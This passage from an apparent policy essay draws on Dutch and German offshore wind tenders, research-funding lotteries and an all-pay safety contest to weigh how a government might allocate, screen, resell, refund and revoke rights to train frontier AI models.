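#### The Dutch tenders

The Dutch government used to award offshore wind sites to whoever asked for the smallest subsidy. When developers became willing to build without one, it had to choose between them on other grounds. *Policy choices and outcomes for offshore wind auctions globally* (2022) reports that some commentators called the new tenders a "beauty contest", because some of the criteria were not standardised.

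The government later added a financial bid to the criteria. In a 2024 tender for two large sites, quality counted for 85% of the points (offshoreWIND.biz, 2024). The energy company Eneco, which had withdrawn from the tender, argued that the quality criteria no longer distinguished bidders well and that a company could win by offering much more money, up to €420 million a year for 40 years.

Money ended up playing a much smaller part. *Result permitting round offshore wind energy* (2024), from the Directorate-General for Climate and Energy, gives the winning bids as just over €1 million a year for one site and €20 million for the other. Each site had only two ranked applications. For the first, the government gave most weight to protecting nature, and the winner promised artificial reefs at more than 75% of its turbines. For the second, it gave most weight to fitting wind power into the energy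 system. Zeevonk, a joint venture of the energy company Vattenfall and an investment firm, won that site. It promised a large electrolyser, which uses electricity to make hydrogen, and a floating solar park ten times as large as any then planned in the Netherlands.

Fourteen months later, the government told parliament that it was changing Zeevonk's permit. Ministry of Climate Policy and Green Growth's *Structural Vision for Offshore Wind Energy* (2025) sets out the new terms:

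| | Winning bid | Amended permit |
|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | 2 GW in 2029 | 1 GW in 2029 and 1 GW in 2032 |
| Electrolyser or similar | 1 GW | At least 500 MW, in early 2033 |
| Floating solar park | 50 MW | 6 MW by 2028, and 50 MW only if feasible |
| Payments to the state | €800 million | €400 million |

Zeevonk had a better excuse than the Swedish phone companies. It had planned to sell its hydrogen through a pipeline, but after awarding the permit, the government postponed the pipeline from 2028 to 2032. The accounting firm KPMG examined Zeevonk's financial models and concluded that the changes did not appear to overcompensate the company.

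The rules normally allow an amendment only if the application's total score stays the same. The ministry used an exception in general administrative law because it saw no good alternative. If it had held Zeevonk to the bid, the company would probably have given up the permit, the state would have lost almost all of the promised payments, and few other developers would have wanted the site. The ministry also concluded that the losing bid probably would not have survived the pipeline delay.

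RVO (2025), the Dutch enterprise agency, told applicants for a later site that winners must carry out their projects as submitted or face penalty payments, and that no amendment may lower any of their scores. Such a rule works only if the government is willing to lose the project. A developer halfway through a training run could make a similar case for relaxing its safety promises, perhaps because testing was taking longer than expected or a rival had moved ahead. It would therefore be safer to award points only for protections that inspectors can check before the sale.

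#### Germany's two kinds of auction

Germany has used scoring auctions for offshore wind sites that the state had already surveyed and price competition for the rest. In 2023, four unsurveyed sites totalling 7 gigawatts (GW) attracted bids of €12.6 billion, or about €1.8 billion per GW (IWR, *WindSeeG-Novelle*, 2026). The scoring auctions that year raised €784 million for 1.8 GW, or about €0.44 billion per GW, according to the energy regulator (Bundesnetzagentur, 2024).

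Scoring probably explains only part of the difference. For the surveyed sites, some companies had a right to take the winner's place, which could have discouraged others from bidding. No company had that right the following year, but Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of the offshore wind power auctions for centrally pre-investigated sites* (2024) shows just five bids for three sites, one of which had a single bidder.

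In August 2025, a scoring auction for two more German offshore wind sites attracted no bids. The industry association said the rules put too much risk on companies, according to offshoreWIND.biz's *Germany's 2.5 GW Offshore Wind Tender Fails to Attract Bids* (2025). The economy minister, Katherina Reiche, blamed the market and the location, saying the water was deep and erosion could threaten the foundations, according to OE Digital's *Germany* (2025).

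A Dutch tender also failed that October. The Ministry of Climate Policy and Green Growth's *Outcome tender Nederwiek I-A (October 2025)* (2025) attributes this to higher costs and to industry switching to electricity more slowly than expected, which made it hard to sell the power in advance. The government returned to subsidies of up to €104 per megawatt-hour in its 2026 tender, according to RVO's *1 GW subsidy tender for offshore wind energy in 2026* (2026).

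Germany's price-only auctions had problems too, so these failures don't show that scoring drives bidders away. On 2 December 2026, the German cabinet backed a plan to let companies return six offshore wind sites they had won in 2023 and 2024 with bids totalling €15.6 billion. Parliament has not yet approved the plan. IWR's *Offshore-Windenergie unter Druck* (2026) reports that TotalEnergies, BP and EnBW hold the sites, which could support 9.5 GW of wind power.

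*Kabinett will zu teuer erkaufte Offshore-Windparkrechte für 9,5 Gigawatt neu vergeben* (Weber, 2026) reports that TotalEnergies and a BP joint venture complain of late grid connections and of a new law that would guarantee revenue for future wind farms, which would compete with theirs for customers. But the companies had so far paid only a tenth of their bids, so, like NextWave, they could bid high, wait to see how the market developed and try to leave if it went badly.

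If nobody bid for a training right, less training would take place than the cap allowed. A government that wants wind farms has to treat an auction with no bids as a failure, but one that wants to limit training could leave the right unsold. That would put it in a stronger position to refuse if a winner asked for easier terms.

### Draws among qualified applicants

Research funders sometimes use lotteries to choose among proposals that experts have already judged good enough. The British Academy introduced a draw for its small research grants in 2022, partly to reduce assessors' workload in a heavily oversubscribed programme and partly to avoid unconscious bias. Its assessors now decide only whether an application meets the standard.

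A draw among the applications that meet the standard loses little if experts can't reliably rank them. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany tested this by funding some projects chosen by a jury and others drawn by lot from preselected applications. The two groups had very similar publications, patents and effects on careers, according to DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*. The foundation received no complaints from applicants, and jury members who at first doubted the lottery came to support it.

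The Austrian Science Fund uses a draw in its programme for risky research. Its board first screens anonymous proposals, then an international jury decides which are worth funding, and a draw helps to choose among those. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre describes an evaluation that compared the programme with the fund's ordinary grants. The draw made applicants' chances depend less on their past citations. The funded projects' results also varied more, and about a quarter of the grant holders said their projects had not achieved their original aims.

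More variation is a success for this programme, which pays at most €175,000 per project. A failure costs little, while a breakthrough could be worth a great deal. With training rights, the worst outcomes matter much more, so most of the protection has to come from the test. If a stricter test cut the share of dangerous developers among those who qualify from 5% to 1%, the chance that a draw for three rights picks at least one would fall from about 14% to 3%.

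A draw also ignores differences in value. Research funders cannot measure these with bids, but a government selling training rights could. In the example, B, D, E and F would qualify if the safety screen allowed harm of up to 3. Drawing three of them at random would give an average net value of about 10.1, compared with 14.5 for an auction. A draw becomes more attractive if the government suspects that high bids reflect foreclosure value, or if it particularly wants to give newcomers a chance. The government would need to limit each owner to one entry, however many affiliates it had.

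Random selection can also help a funder learn what its money achieves. Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some grants at random among applicants shortlisted by peer review. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used these draws as an experiment in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, comparing the later output of 88 researchers who had or had not won. A regulator could in principle compare developers in the same way, but with six applicants a year it would need almost 15 years to reach a sample that large.

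### Competing by spending on safety

A pass-or-fail test gives developers no reason to be safer than it requires. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Bornstein, Che and colleagues prove this in a simple model and propose a contest as a remedy. Two of them later proposed the cap on electricity for running models.

Their contest is an all-pay auction, in which losers as well as winners bear the cost of their bids. The bid is the money a developer spends on making its model safer or fairer, and nobody can recover that money after losing. The contest has four steps:

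1. The regulator sets a minimum standard, which costs p to reach, and announces a reward for doing better.
2. Each developer decides how much to spend, then submits its model.
3. The regulator rejects models below the standard and approves all the others for release.
4. It pairs the approved models at random, and the safer model in each pair earns the reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval.

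Suppose the reward is worth v to a developer, and F(z) is the share of developers that value it at less than z. In equilibrium, when no developer can gain by changing its own spending alone, each spends

b = p + v × F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

which is more than p. If developers' valuations of the reward are spread evenly between zero and M, the extra spending comes to v² ÷ 2M. With M at $100 million, a developer that values the reward at $80 million spends an extra $32 million, while one that values it at $40 million spends only $8 million.

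Developers spend an average of about $17 million extra each on safety, or $33 million per pair. The winner of a typical pair values the reward at about $67 million, so a regulator that paid in cash would spend about two dollars for every extra dollar that developers spent on safety. Offering faster approval instead could cost the regulator much less.

Bornstein and colleagues calculate that their contest would raise spending on compliance by up to 20%, and the share of developers taking part by up to 15%, compared with a minimum standard alone. These figures come from simulations with assumed distributions of value, not from observing real companies. In the paper's one test on trained models, image classifiers treated racial groups more equally when the training data contained more images from the minority group. This supports the assumption that better compliance costs more, but only for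 one fairly simple kind of compliance.

The model makes two stronger assumptions: that safety is a single score the regulator can measure as accurately as the developer can, and that the same spending buys the same safety for everyone. With frontier models, a developer could spend heavily on making a dangerous design safer and still end up with a riskier model than a cautious rival. It could also spend the money on doing well in the regulator's tests.

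The proposal also concerns the release of finished models and doesn't limit how many may pass. To allocate a training cap, a government would have to make the prize the right to train and judge each developer's safeguards before training. Losing developers would have spent money protecting models they could not train. This would be less wasteful than the huge volume of paperwork for cellular licences, because better security would still protect the developers' existing models, but some of the effort would be duplicated.

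The government could give a smaller reward to developers that already hold rights, for example by refunding part of the price after each run to the half with the best-tested safeguards. This would encourage developers to exceed the minimum without letting small differences in scores decide who trains.

### Testing later buyers

Resale can undo a safety screen within days. Suppose B, D and E win the rights after passing the test, and the law allows them to sell to anyone. A right is worth 5 to D and 10 to A, so A buys D's. A right is worth 4 to E and 7 to C, so C buys E's. The holders are then A, B and C, as if there had been no test. Net value falls from 14.5 to 13, or to 7 if A's true harm is 12.

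Every buyer therefore has to pass the same test as the original applicants. Dutch offshore wind permits are a precedent. Since January 2024, the government's investment screening bureau has examined wind farm owners for national security risks, both when the state awards a permit and when control of a licensed wind farm changes hands. The second check covers a takeover of the company as well as a sale of the permit. Sweden had no such check when Telia, which had failed the test for a 3G licence, gained the use of one through a joint venture.

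The government has to recalculate a harm charge each time a right is resold. Suppose D has paid 1 for its estimated harm and is considering selling to C, whose estimated harm is 5. If the charge stayed at 1, C would offer up to 7 for a right worth 5 to D, and the sale would add 4 of harm. If the government instead refunded D's charge and charged C 5, C would offer at most 2. D would want at least 4, since selling would also get it a refund of 1, so it would keep the right.

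Safety tests don't prevent one safe developer from buying too many rights. Suppose B would earn an extra 6 for every rival it kept out of the market. It could buy the rights of D and E, which are worth 5 and 4 to them, and leave both unused. Net value would fall from 14.5 to 7. B's extra profit doesn't add to net value because it comes at the expense of rivals and customers. A limit of one right per owner would prevent this, but it would not have stopped C from shutting out D in the original auction, because C needed only one right to do that.

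Phone regulators often require companies to use their licences, so that nobody can buy them just to keep them idle. The same rule would be a mistake for training rights, because it would push developers into runs they might otherwise cancel for safety reasons. A limit on how many rights each developer can hold restricts hoarding without creating that pressure.

### Returning, revoking and renewing rights

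Some developers will want to give up a right after a worrying test or a change in the market. Germany's plan for wind farms would let companies hand back their sites once if they paid penalties, gave up all legal claims and transferred their survey data to the authorities in return for a fixed payment. They and their affiliates could not bid for the same sites again. The government had ruled out such returns as recently as August 2026, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German economy ministry weighs exit option for some offshore wind site holders* (2026).

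A refund for an unused training right would make it cheaper to stop a dangerous run, but it would also encourage reckless bids. Suppose a right is equally likely to be worth $3 billion or $1 billion. Without refunds, a developer will bid up to $2 billion. If it can always get 80% of its money back, it will bid up to $2.5 billion, because in the bad case it can return the right for $2 billion. The government could prevent most of this overbidding by giving refunds only when an independent inspector agreed that the developer had stopped for safety reasons.

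Revocation is for holders that break the rules and want to continue. The threat of revocation is more credible if another qualified developer can take over. With the harm charge, E is waiting for a right, but a screen that passes only B, D and E leaves nobody in reserve. The Dutch ministry also had nobody in reserve when it decided to amend Zeevonk's permit. An unused right is less of a problem for a government that wants to limit training. If D's true harm is 9, revoking its right before training begins raises net value from 6.5 to 10.5, even if nobody replaces it.

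Fast enforcement matters more for training rights than it did for phone or wind licences. The dispute over NextWave's licences lasted years, while a training run could be over in months. A developer that has lost its right may also still have the model. The law would need to let a regulator suspend a run immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. The suspension order would also have to cover copies of the partly trained model, because the developer might otherwise finish training them elsewhere.

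Short-term rights reduce the need for revocation, because a regulator can refuse to let a developer bid again if the developer fails the next test. A developer that the regulator wrongly passed could use a one-year right for at most a year, but the regulator would have to build a legal case to end a five-year right early. Developers also need time to plan, so a right could last long enough for one training run and its tests, plus any safety pause that an inspector has confirmed.
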